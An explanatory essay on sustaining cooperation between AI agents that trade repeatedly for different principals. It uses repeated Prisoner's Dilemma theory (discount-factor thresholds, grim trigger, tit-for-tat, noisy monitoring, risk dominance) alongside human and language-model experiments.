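# Sustaining Cooperation Between AI Agents That Deal Repeatedly for Different Principals

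## The repeated dilemma between two principals' agents

Two AI agents that trade with each other repeatedly, each for a different person or firm, face a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent can gain by cheating the other in any one deal, but both sides do better over many deals if neither cheats. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the underlying game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and economists, biologists and computer scientists have since used it to study how cooperation can last without an outside authority to enforce it.

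Here, an AI agent is a language model with software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, take it and observe the result. The principal is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that receives the gains and losses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, instead defines the principal by authority, as whoever authorises the agent and ultimately answers for its actions. Both definitions usually apply to the same firm.

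Agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within preset limits, though a human still negotiates for the supplier. Reid and colleagues think it is a short step from this to negotiations with agents on both sides.

### A single deal

Suppose a retailer orders the same product from a manufacturer every month, and each firm leaves the dealings to an agent. The manufacturer's agent can deliver full quality, or it can save its principal money by delivering lower quality that nobody will notice until the goods arrive. The retailer's agent can pay the invoice in full, or it can invent deductions, such as for damage that never happened. The manufacturer ships the goods before it receives payment, and the retailer pays before anyone inspects them, so each agent acts before it sees what the other did.

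An agent cooperates, or shows restraint, when it delivers full quality or pays in full, because it forgoes an immediate gain at the other side's expense. It defects when it takes that gain. The table below shows the payoffs per deal, with the supplier's first in each cell.

| | Buyer's agent pays in full | Buyer's agent invents deductions |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier's agent delivers full quality** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
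| **Supplier's agent delivers reduced quality** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

By custom, T (5) is the payoff to a side that defects on a cooperator, R (3) is the payoff to each side when both cooperate, P (1) is the payoff to each when both defect, and S (0) is the payoff to a side that cooperates with a defector. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) call these values conventional in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, and any others will do as long as T is greater than R, R is greater than P, and P is greater than S. Researchers usually add that 2R must exceed T + S, as Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) do in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Here 2R is 6 and T + S is 5, so if the two agents took turns defecting on each other, each principal would average 2.5 points per deal, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

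In a single deal, the supplier's agent does better by reducing quality, whatever the buyer's agent does. If the buyer's agent pays in full, reduced quality earns the supplier 5 and full quality earns 3. If the buyer's agent invents deductions, reduced quality earns 1 and full quality earns nothing. The buyer's agent faces the same payoffs, so it does better by inventing deductions. Both agents therefore defect, and each principal gets 1, although each would have got 3 from full quality and full payment.

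A promise beforehand doesn't change this. The two agents could agree on full quality and full payment, but each would still earn more by breaking its word when it came time to act. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, describe such promises as cheap talk unless something makes them credible, such as a contract that an outside authority enforces.

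In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single deal, because an agent that switched to cooperation alone would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to defection alone would raise its payoff from 3 to 5.

Current language models tend to defect in a single deal, as the theory predicts. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models, most of them from 2025, a set of one-shot dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The newer models defected almost every time, with or without step-by-step reasoning, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, so we can't infer from this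 result what an agent does when its principal asks it to deal fairly.

### What repetition adds

In a series of deals, a strategy is a rule that gives a move for every possible history, rather than the single move it would be in a one-off deal. An agent can therefore base its move on what the other did earlier. By the time of the next order, the retailer has inspected the goods and the manufacturer has seen the payment, so each agent knows what the other did if both can read the evidence correctly. The retailer's agent can then make this month's payment depend on last month's quality, so defecting in one deal can reduce an agent's payoff in later ones.

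Three strategies recur throughout the literature:

- Always defect: defect in every round, whatever has happened.
- Grim trigger: cooperate until the other side defects once, then defect for ever.
- Tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the other side's last move.

The differences show up as soon as one agent cheats. Suppose the supplier's agent delivers full quality in every month except the third. The table shows how a buyer's agent replies under each strategy (C for cooperate, D for defect) and the supplier's total over six months.

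| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Supplier's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's agent | C | C | D | C | C | C | |
| Buyer's agent, always defect | D | D | D | D | D | D | 1 |
| Buyer's agent, grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D | 11 |
| Buyer's agent, tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C | C | 17 |

Six months of full quality would have earned the supplier 18 points against either grim trigger or tit-for-tat. Under tit-for-tat, cheating in month three gains the supplier 2 points that month and loses it 3 in month four, after which both agents cooperate again. Under grim trigger, the buyer's agent never cooperates again. The supplier's agent would then do better to abandon full quality from month four and collect 1 point per deal, for a total of 14. Against a buyer's agent that always defects, the supplier's agent never gains by delivering full quality.

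If the dealings had ended after month three, the cheat would have come out ahead, with 11 points against 9. The retaliation only matters if enough deals follow.

The strategies also differ in what an agent must remember. An agent that always defects needs no record of past moves, one playing tit-for-tat needs to know only the other side's last move, and one playing grim trigger needs to know whether the other side has ever defected.

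Repetition changes how language models behave. When Tewolde and colleagues let the same players meet repeatedly, average payoffs across their four dilemmas rose from 0.07 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from universal cooperation. This is a large increase, but it is still well short of what full cooperation would yield.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, used the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and examined the models' strategies. They told each model that the interaction would last several rounds, then asked it 50 times for its move in the opening round and 50 times for its move after each possible outcome of the previous round. Four models always cooperated in the opening round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 41 of 50 trials. GPT-4o cooperated after mutual cooperation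 and defected after any other outcome, which amounts to grim trigger. None of the five models played always defect under this neutral wording.

### How much the future weighs

A point next month is worth less than a point today because the principal may prefer to have money sooner, and because the retailer may find another manufacturer or drop the product before then. The continuation probability is the chance, after each round, that the same two sides meet again. The discount factor, written δ, combines that chance with the principal's patience to give the weight of the next round relative to the present one.

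If the manufacturer values a point next month at 0.98 of a point today, and the chance of another order is 0.9, then δ is 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.88. A point the month after next is worth δ² today, and so on. A steady 3 points per deal is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ), or about 25 points. Steady mutual defection, at 1 point per deal, is worth about 8.5 points.

Notation varies between papers. Pal and colleagues write w for the probability that the game stops after a round, so their w of 0.1 is a continuation probability of 0.9. Tewolde and colleagues use δ for the continuation probability alone, which is equivalent if the players don't care when they receive their points. They set it at 0.8 in their main experiments, which gives an average of five rounds. In both set-ups, a random draw ends the game. If the players knew which deal was the last, they would face the single-deal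 problem again when they reached it.

The definition of equilibrium carries over to repeated play, with whole strategies in place of single moves. Two agents that always defect are in equilibrium whatever δ is, because neither can influence the other's next move and each gets a better payoff by defecting. Two agents that play grim trigger are also in equilibrium if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P). Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that any outcome of the single game that every player prefers to a given equilibrium of that game can be an equilibrium result under repetition, if the continuation probability is high enough. But universal defection remains an equilibrium for players who expect it of each other.

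Computer experiments on these strategies go back to Axelrod's (1980) *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which reports a tournament between programs written mostly by game theorists. Tit-for-tat won, and won again in a second tournament with 63 programs and no announced match length. Its success depended partly on the other entrants and the tournament format. Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament 25,000 times from the surviving code, and tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns, in a field that happened to suit it. Rapoport and colleagues showed that it would have won the first tournament only 11 per cent of the time if there had been a preliminary stage and a final.

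### Whose future it is

So far we have treated the supplier's agent and the buyer's agent as two lasting players, each with a single future. That is reasonable for a human shopkeeper dealing with a human wholesaler, but with an AI agent, at least three different things could count as the player.

The principal receives the payoffs. The manufacturer gains 5 from a shipment of reduced quality and loses when the retailer retaliates, and it may expect to sell to this retailer for ten years. The agent system, a particular model with its instructions, tools and stored records, chooses the moves. The manufacturer may replace this system with a rival product after a year. The system acts through instances, which are single runs that may each last only minutes.

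Definitions of an instance differ slightly. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) ties an instance to a user and a context window, the text a model can take into account at once. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one chat session. The definition in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) also includes the instance's state, memory and interaction history, and it allows for agents that exist for one task and last only seconds.

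A new instance of an agent can use what earlier instances stored. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) describes a benchmark that opened a fresh conversation for every test question but left the agent's private files in place. The installed agent's stored state therefore persisted without being carried by the model's weights or the earlier dialogue. In the same way, if the manufacturer's agent keeps a file on the retailer, an instance that starts on Monday can respond to a deduction that a different instance discovered on Friday. Without the file, the two firms continue dealing, but the new instance can't tell whether the retailer is a habitual cheat or a reliable customer.

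One could also define the player at a higher level than the individual instance. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) models many instances as projections of a central AI, a single strategic entity that acts through all of them. Such an entity could have a longer future than any one of its customers.

So the future can have several correct lengths at once. Ten years of monthly orders come to 120 deals for the manufacturer. An agent system that the manufacturer replaces after a year handles 12 of them, and an instance that stops after one order handles one. If that instance counted only its own lifetime, its δ would be zero and it would do better to defect, as in a single deal. If it pursued the manufacturer's gains over the whole relationship, it would have good reason to look further ahead. Which of these two horizons counts depends on how the principal sets up its agent.

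The gap matters because retaliation harms the principal. Reid and colleagues observe that deterrents such as dismissal and liability don't apply to agents with transient identities. Wyse and colleagues add that agents people can start and end at will may lack the stable reputation long-term reciprocity depends on. When the buyer's agent invents deductions in reply to a bad shipment, the manufacturer loses money, but the instance that sent the shipment may no longer exist.

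Three questions remain. The first is how large δ must be for the loss of good deals later to outweigh the 2 points that an agent gains by cheating now. The second is which equilibrium the agents reach when δ is large enough, since mutual defection is still an equilibrium and cooperative arrangements may favour one principal over the other. The third is whether cooperation survives if the horizon is short, or if an agent loses its record of earlier deals while the two firms continue to deal with each other.

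## How much future cooperation needs

Suppose both agents play grim trigger, and the supplier's agent is deciding whether to deliver reduced quality this month. If it always delivers full quality, its principal receives R in every deal, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it cheats, its principal receives T this month. The buyer's agent then defects forever, so the supplier's agent does best to defect too, and its principal receives P in every later deal. The total from cheating is T + δP/(1 − δ).

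Restraint pays if the first total is at least as large as the second:

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives:

R ≥ T(1 − δ) + δP

Moving the terms in δ to the left and the rest to the right gives:

δ(T − P) ≥ T − R

T − P is positive, so we can divide by it:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At that value, full quality is worth 3/0.5 = 6 points and cheating is worth 5 + 1 = 6, so the supplier's agent does equally well either way. Planning to cheat in a later month doesn't help, because the agent will face the same choice then. The buyer's agent has the same payoffs, so it has the same threshold.

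No other strategy could sustain steady cooperation at a lower δ than grim trigger. An agent can always get at least P per deal by defecting, so no punishment can push a cheating agent below P, and grim trigger keeps it at P forever. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, therefore call grim trigger the strongest possible punishment.

Economists usually trace the argument to Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). A supergame is a game repeated without end. In the paper, firms can keep prices high as long as each expects any cheating to bring back ordinary competition permanently. Most theorists then assumed that players gave distant rounds the same weight as near ones. Fudenberg and Maskin, who later proved a general version of the folk theorem, name Friedman as an early exception.

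### Temptation and punishment

An equivalent condition is δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P). If the principals don't care when they receive their points, the left side is the number of deals they can expect after the present one. The right side is the one-off gain from cheating divided by the loss from punishment in each later deal. In the example, a firm gains 2 points by cheating and loses 2 points per deal when punished, so the two firms need to expect at least one further deal, or two counting the present one.

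Now suppose the payoffs are T = 5.5, R = 3, P = 2.5 and S = 0. Perhaps the retailer has found a use for low-quality goods and the manufacturer has adjusted to deductions, so mutual defection is almost as good as cooperation. Cheating now gains 2.5 points, but punishment takes away only 0.5 points per deal. Offsetting the gain takes five further deals, or six in all, and the threshold rises to 2.5/3, or about 0.83. Two firms that expect four deals could sustain cooperation with the first set of payoffs but not with the second.

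Most of that increase comes from the milder punishment. If P had stayed at 1, raising T to 5.5 would have moved the threshold only from 0.5 to about 0.56. An agent's incentive to deal honestly can therefore weaken because its principal no longer has much to lose from a breakdown, even if cheating is hardly more tempting than before.

Experiments on people support the threshold as a rough guide. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 subjects played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. Most of the games had a random end. In the first round of their first game, 34 per cent of subjects cooperated when δ was below the threshold and 51 per cent when it was above. By their seventh game, the figures were 14 and 49 per cent. The main effect of experience was that people cooperated less below the threshold, where in theory cooperation can't last. About half still defected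 above it, where cooperation could last.

In *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?*, Bruttel ran experiments with pairs of sellers who set prices repeatedly. Her results support the intuitive view that cooperation is more stable when δ is further above the threshold, although in theory the size of the margin makes no difference. A principal that wants its agent to cooperate therefore has reason to aim for a δ well above 0.5.

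### Why tit-for-tat needs more

Tit-for-tat punishes a cheat less severely, because the cheat can end the punishment. As in the six-month example, a supplier's agent that cheats once and then returns to full quality gains T − R now and loses R − S a month later. The cheating doesn't pay if:

δ(R − S) ≥ T − R, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, δ must be at least 2/3. The supplier's agent could also defect forever, but that is no better than cooperating if δ is at least 0.5, the same threshold as under grim trigger. Tit-for-tat has to deter both plans, so δ must meet the higher threshold.

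Tit-for-tat needs a higher δ than grim trigger only when T + S exceeds R + P, as it does in the example. With the second set of payoffs, R − S and T − P are both 3, so both strategies have a threshold of 0.83.

An agent also might not carry out tit-for-tat's punishment. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) is a report for the European Commission on how firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. It says that effective retaliation must cost the cheating firm enough to deter cheating, and must still be in the retaliating firm's interest after the cheating has happened.

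Grim trigger meets the second condition, since neither agent gains by cooperating alone while the other defects. Tit-for-tat often fails it. If both agents follow tit-for-tat and the supplier's agent cheats once, the retailer's agent retaliates the next month. The supplier's agent copies that move the month after, and the two keep alternating. At δ = 0.9, this alternation is worth about 26 points to the retailer from the month of its first retaliation, while overlooking the bad shipment would restore cooperation and be worth 30. A supplier's agent that works this out may doubt that the retailer's agent would retaliate.

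### What goes into the discount factor

Besides the principal's patience and the chance of another deal, δ depends on how much time passes between deals.

For a firm that faces no risk and can borrow and lend freely, Ivaldi and colleagues set the weight of the next period at 1/(1 + r), where r is the interest rate per period. A threshold of 0.5 then corresponds to an interest rate of 100 per cent between deals, and a threshold of 0.83 to 20 per cent. A manufacturer that borrows at 10 per cent a year and deals monthly gives next month's points a weight of about 0.99. Impatience alone will hardly stop a firm from cooperating at monthly intervals unless it is desperate for cash, so the chance that the dealings end matters far more.

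Frequent dealing raises δ because less interest accrues between deals and the relationship is less likely to end before the next one. Suppose the annual interest rate is 10 per cent and the relationship has an even chance of ending within a year. The table shows δ for different intervals between deals, and whether grim trigger can sustain cooperation at each.

| Interval between deals | δ | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 (needs 0.5) | Payoffs 5.5, 3, 2.5, 0 (needs 0.83) |
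|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.45 | No | No |
| Three months | 0.82 | Yes | No |
| One month | 0.94 | Yes | Yes |
| One day | 0.998 | Yes | Yes |

Software agents can trade far more often than human buyers and sellers. This makes cooperation easier if the risk of parting depends on elapsed time, because the relationship is then less likely to end between one deal and the next. If a retailer instead reconsiders its supplier after every order, with a one-in-ten chance of leaving each time, the continuation probability is 0.9 per deal, however quickly the orders follow each other.

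Interest rates also change, which changes the weight δ that firms give to the future. Dal Bó (2002), in *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations*, showed that the prices and profits colluding firms can sustain depend on both the level of δ and how much it fluctuates.

Each principal has its own δ, and both must reach the threshold. The chance of another deal is the same for both, but their need for money may differ. Suppose that chance is 0.9 and the manufacturer's δ is about 0.88, as before, but the retailer is so short of cash that it values a point next month at only half a point today. The retailer's δ is then 0.45. An agent that acts for the retailer's benefit will invent deductions even if the manufacturer's agent is playing grim trigger. If the manufacturer's agent can foresee this, it will reduce quality too, even though its own principal is patient.

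The thresholds can also differ between the parties. In Ivaldi and colleagues' model, two firms share a monopoly profit, and a firm that cheats takes all of it once and nothing afterwards. A firm with a share s needs a δ of at least 1 − s. A firm with a 30 per cent share therefore needs at least 0.7, while its partner, with 70 per cent, needs only 0.3. Cooperation holds only if both firms meet their own thresholds.

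### When cheating takes time to discover

So far the buyer's agent has learned of a bad shipment before the next deal. Suppose instead that the defect only shows when customers return the product, and the supplier's agent can cheat for L deals before the punishment starts. The supplier then receives T for L deals and P afterwards. Restraint pays if:

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + δ^L × P/(1 − δ)

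Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging as before gives:

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

When L is 1, this is the original condition. When L is 3, the example needs δ³ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.79. At that threshold, the expected relationship lasts nearly five deals instead of two. With the second set of payoffs, δ must be at least 0.94, or about 17 deals.

More frequent deals don't make restraint more attractive unless the principals also speed up inspection. If poor quality takes three months to discover, the supplier's agent has 13 chances to cheat before discovery when it deals weekly and thousands when it deals hourly. With the interest rate and the risk of parting used in the table, δ^L is 0.82 in both cases, the same as for a single three-month interval.

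### When honest play looks like cheating

An agent may also retaliate against a partner that did nothing wrong. A carrier might damage a shipment, and the buyer's agent might blame the manufacturer. Suppose cheating is always detected, but in each deal there is a chance ε that honest play looks like defection and triggers permanent punishment by both agents.

Write V for the value of cooperating from now on. The principal receives R today. Next round, cooperation continues with probability 1 − ε, or mutual defection begins with probability ε:

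V = R + δ[(1 − ε)V + εP/(1 − δ)]

An agent that cheats still gets T + δP/(1 − δ). Setting V to at least that amount and simplifying gives:

δ(1 − ε) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

A false alarm thus weakens the incentive to cooperate in the same way as a higher chance that the firms stop dealing with each other. With ε = 0.05, the δ needed in the example rises slightly, from 0.5 to about 0.53.

The effect on payoffs is much larger. Solving for V and multiplying by 1 − δ gives the average payoff per deal, meaning the steady payoff that would have the same total value:

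P + (1 − δ)(R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − ε))

At δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this is 1 + 0.2/0.145, or about 2.38, down from 3. Cooperating is in both agents' interest, but their principals still lose about a fifth of the payoff because an agent eventually misreads a shipment.

The remedy is to make the punishment temporary. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) model a cartel whose members can't see each other's output. They see only the market price, which falls when a member overproduces or when demand is weak. The members restrict output until the price drops below an agreed trigger, then compete normally for a fixed number of periods, whatever the price does, before restricting output again. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a return to normal competition more likely, and in equilibrium the two effects balance.

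In this model no firm ever cheats, yet price wars recur, and every firm knows that weak demand caused them. The firms must still punish low prices, because otherwise any of them could overproduce and blame weak demand.

The same idea helps the two agents in the example. Suppose δ and ε are still 0.9 and 0.05, and after any apparent defection both agents defect for a fixed number of months and then cooperate again.

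| Length of punishment | What cheating costs later | Does it outweigh the gain of 2? | Average payoff if both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.6 | No | – |
| Two months | 3.0 | Yes | 2.84 |
| For ever | 11.8 | Yes | 2.38 |

A two-month punishment is the shortest that deters cheating, and it recovers about three quarters of the points lost to false alarms under grim trigger. A longer punishment would lose points unnecessarily. If δ were lower, the punishment would have to last longer, and close to the threshold it would have to be permanent.

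Both agents must know when a punishment starts and ends. Green and Porter assume that every firm sees the same price, and they think such an intricate scheme would probably need an explicit agreement. The buyer's and supplier's agents would need something similar, such as a shared inspection record. If only the buyer's agent saw the evidence, the supplier's agent would see unexplained deductions and might mistake them for cheating.

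### The size of the stakes

Multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change the threshold, because the number appears in both T − R and T − P and cancels. With payoffs of 5,000, 3,000, 1,000 and 0, δ must still be at least 0.5. Ivaldi and colleagues likewise find that market size has no effect on the threshold in their model.

This holds only if the later deals grow with the present one. Suppose the retailer places a single order ten times the usual size and then goes back to normal orders. Cheating on the large order gains 20 points, but the punishment still takes away only 2 points per deal, so cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.91. An agent that has dealt honestly for years may therefore have good reason to cheat on an unusually large order.

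As the theory predicts, people don't seem to cooperate more or less when only the units of the payoffs change. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no significant effect of payoff scale on cooperation in their pooled data. They also cite an experiment in which people cooperated as much with payoffs in cents as with payoffs in dollars.

Language models don't follow the rule. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had five models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoffs were penalties. Each agent received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other received 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, varied the language of the prompt, and told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish. The models played 10,000 games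 in all.

The agents knew that the game would last ten rounds, so the experiment can't show whether models respond to the threshold for open-ended dealings. It does test whether the scale of the penalties affects cooperation, since multiplying the penalties doesn't change which move is better in any round. The table gives each model's lowest and highest average cooperation rate across the ten scales.

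| Model | Lowest | Highest | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | 24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | 19 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% | 49% | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 8 |

Cooperation varied with the size of the penalties in all five models, by more than chance would explain. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary values. GPT also became more cooperative before levelling off, while Qwen became slightly less so. Most of the change came at the low end, where the penalties were fractions. An earlier version of the study, which tested GPT-4o and two other older models at three scales, found more cooperation at higher stakes in every model, but that pattern did not hold for every model in the larger experiment.

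Instructions also had different effects at different scales. At the two smallest, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. At the larger scales, Gemini and Claude responded as expected, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told to be selfish. Huynh and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including how models process fractions and how each company trains its model, but their design can't distinguish between them. The Arabic and Chinese prompts also described the payoffs as penalties while telling the agents to maximise a reward, which makes comparisons between languages unreliable.

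A retailer that tests its agent with prices in pounds therefore can't assume the agent will behave the same way with prices in thousands of pounds, even though the incentives are identical.

In the records of play, all five models' moves depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's. Four were more likely to cooperate after the partner had cooperated, but Qwen was slightly less likely to. The threshold shows when retaliation is severe enough to deter cheating, but it applies only if the other agent will retaliate. An agent that mostly repeats its own last move is a weak deterrent, however long the two firms expect to deal with each other.

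## Why agents may defect even when cooperation can pay

Two agents may fail to cooperate even if both would punish cheating and both principals care enough about the future. A δ above 0.5 makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium at any δ. Here there is only one cooperative arrangement, full quality for full payment, so the agents can't disagree over how to share the gains, as they might in other settings. But neither agent can be sure the other will choose that arrangement.

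### A choice between two strategies

Suppose that before the first deal, each agent has to choose between grim trigger and always defect. The table shows the supplier's total payoff, with values for δ = 0.9. The buyer's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Buyer's agent plays grim trigger | Buyer's agent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier's agent plays grim trigger** | R/(1 − δ) = 30 | S + δP/(1 − δ) = 9 |
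| **Supplier's agent always defects** | T + δP/(1 − δ) = 14 | P/(1 − δ) = 10 |

Each agent does best by playing the same strategy as its partner. Against a partner that plays grim trigger, an agent earns 16 points more by playing grim trigger than by always defecting. Against a partner that always defects, it earns 1 point less. It is therefore an equilibrium for both agents to play grim trigger and also for both to always defect, although each principal gets three times as much when both play grim trigger.

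The 1 point is P − S, which an agent loses by dealing honestly with a cheat in the first deal. Both agents defect after that deal, so the loss is the same at any δ, while the gain rises from 1 point at δ = 0.6 to 16 points at δ = 0.9.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance in 1988 as a way to choose between two equilibria like these. A strategy risk-dominates another if it does better against an opponent equally likely to play either. Grim trigger passes this test if its gain against grim trigger is at least as large as its loss against always defect:

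R/(1 − δ) − T − δP/(1 − δ) ≥ P − S

Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives:

R − P ≥ (1 − δ)(T − S), or δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, δ must be at least 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. If the principals don't care when they receive their points, this means an expected 2.5 deals rather than the 2 needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium. With the previous section's payoffs of 5.5, 3, 2.5 and 0, δ must be at least 0.91 rather than 0.83, so the gap in expected deals is wider, at 11 rather than 6.

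Tit-for-tat would give the same result as grim trigger in this comparison, because it also cooperates with a cooperative partner and loses only the first deal against a partner that always defects.

### How confident an agent must be

An agent rarely has reason to think that its partner is exactly as likely to cooperate as to defect. Let p be the probability it assigns to the partner playing grim trigger. Grim trigger is then the better choice if:

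p × gain ≥ (1 − p) × loss, or p ≥ loss/(gain + loss)

In the example the loss is 1 and the gain is (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ), so p must be at least (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| δ | Gain if the partner plays grim trigger | Loss if the partner always defects | Lowest belief that makes cooperating worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 1 | 1/7 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 1 | 1/17 |

At the cooperation threshold, an agent should cooperate only if it is certain that its partner will too. At δ = 0.9, it should cooperate even if it thinks the partner will probably cheat, because the loss from one bad deal is small compared with the gain from a long run of good ones.

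S matters here although it doesn't appear in the cooperation threshold. That threshold assumes that both agents play grim trigger and know it, so neither ever cooperates with a defector. An agent that doubts its partner has to consider S, the payoff from cooperating with a defector. Suppose a principal loses 4 points when its agent deals honestly with a cheat, instead of getting nothing, so that S is −4. The cooperation threshold is still 0.5, but the risk-dominance threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.78. At δ = 0.8, the lowest belief that makes cooperating worthwhile rises from 1/7 to 5/11. A principal could therefore make its agent more willing to cooperate by limiting the possible loss on the first deal, for example by starting with a small order.

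### What people do

Matthias Blonski, Peter Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo tested whether S matters in experiments with 200 people, published in 2011. In one game, the payoffs were equivalent to 5, 3, 1 and −15, and δ was 0.75. This was above the cooperation threshold, which was 0.5 as in the running example, but below the risk-dominance threshold of 0.9. Dal Bó and Fréchette single this game out in their survey for its very low cooperation.

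Another of their games had a δ of 0.875 and payoffs equivalent to 4, 3, 1 and −6. About a third of people cooperated in the first round of their seventh game. In a different group's experiment, with the same δ but payoffs equivalent to about 3.7, 3, 1 and 0.3, 86 per cent did. Both games were far above the cooperation threshold, but cooperating was worthwhile only if a player put the chance of the other cooperating at 0.35 or more in the first game and 0.05 or more in the second.

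*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) shows the effect of experience most clearly. In its experiment, 266 students each played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a new random partner for every game. T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12 throughout. Dal Bó and Fréchette varied R and the continuation probability, so that some games fell below the cooperation threshold, some between the two thresholds and some above both.

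Below the threshold at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium, 29 per cent of people cooperated in the opening rounds of the earliest games, but under 6 per cent did after more than 110 rounds of play. Between this threshold and a second, higher one, cooperation also fell, from 31 to 22 per cent. People in this middle group who learned from experience mostly learned to defect, even though cooperation was an equilibrium. Above both thresholds, cooperation rose from 47 to 71 per cent.

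The survey's pooled data show a similar split. Where cooperation was risk-dominant, 54 per cent of people cooperated in their first game and 56 per cent in their seventh. Where it was not risk-dominant, which includes games below the cooperation threshold, the rate fell from 36 to 16 per cent.

Risk dominance still doesn't guarantee cooperation. In three of the nine sessions above both thresholds in the 2011 experiment, cooperation was lower in the last game than in the first. The lowest belief needed explains more of the variation, as the six versions of the game show. The last column gives average first-round cooperation across all games.

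| R | δ | δ minus the cooperation threshold | Lowest belief needed | People who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | −0.22 | Cooperating never pays | 10% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 26% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 19% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 85% |

The margin above the cooperation threshold does not fully predict how much people cooperate. The game in the fourth row has a larger margin than the game in the fifth, but people cooperated much less in it because they needed more confidence in their partner.

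Few of these students can have calculated the required belief, but they did respond to how their partners behaved. In the pooled data, people were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so. A group whose beliefs start close to the required level could therefore settle on either equilibrium, depending on whom its members happen to meet first.

Reducing the choice to two strategies also seems reasonable, because always defect and tit-for-tat together accounted for about 80 per cent of the data in the later games of the 2011 experiment.

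### More partners to doubt

If doubt about a partner prevents cooperation, adding partners should make cooperation less likely. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues tested this in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* with groups of two, four and ten people. A group succeeded only if everyone cooperated. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another, and defecting gained a person either $9 or $1 in a round.

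With two players and a $9 gain, a person must believe the partner will cooperate with probability at least 1/3 for cooperation to pay. With four players, all three partners must cooperate. If their choices are independent, this requires p³ ≥ 1/3, or a belief of at least 0.69 about each partner. Lowering the gain to $1 brings the required belief about each partner back to 1/3, so the researchers could vary group size without changing it.

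| Players | Gain from defecting | Lowest belief about each partner | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 79% | 41% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 4% | 1% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 36% | 18% |

These figures come from the last five of 20 repeated games. The required belief predicts cooperation in later rounds fairly well, except that four players with a $9 gain cooperated even less than expected. It is much worse at predicting cooperation in the first round, where people were far more willing to try cooperating when they had only $1 to lose. So an agent's cooperative first move is weak evidence that cooperation will last.

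The result also matters for chains of firms. If a good delivery depends on restraint by the agents of a manufacturer, a carrier, a warehouse and a retailer, each agent may defect in conditions where any two of them would have cooperated.

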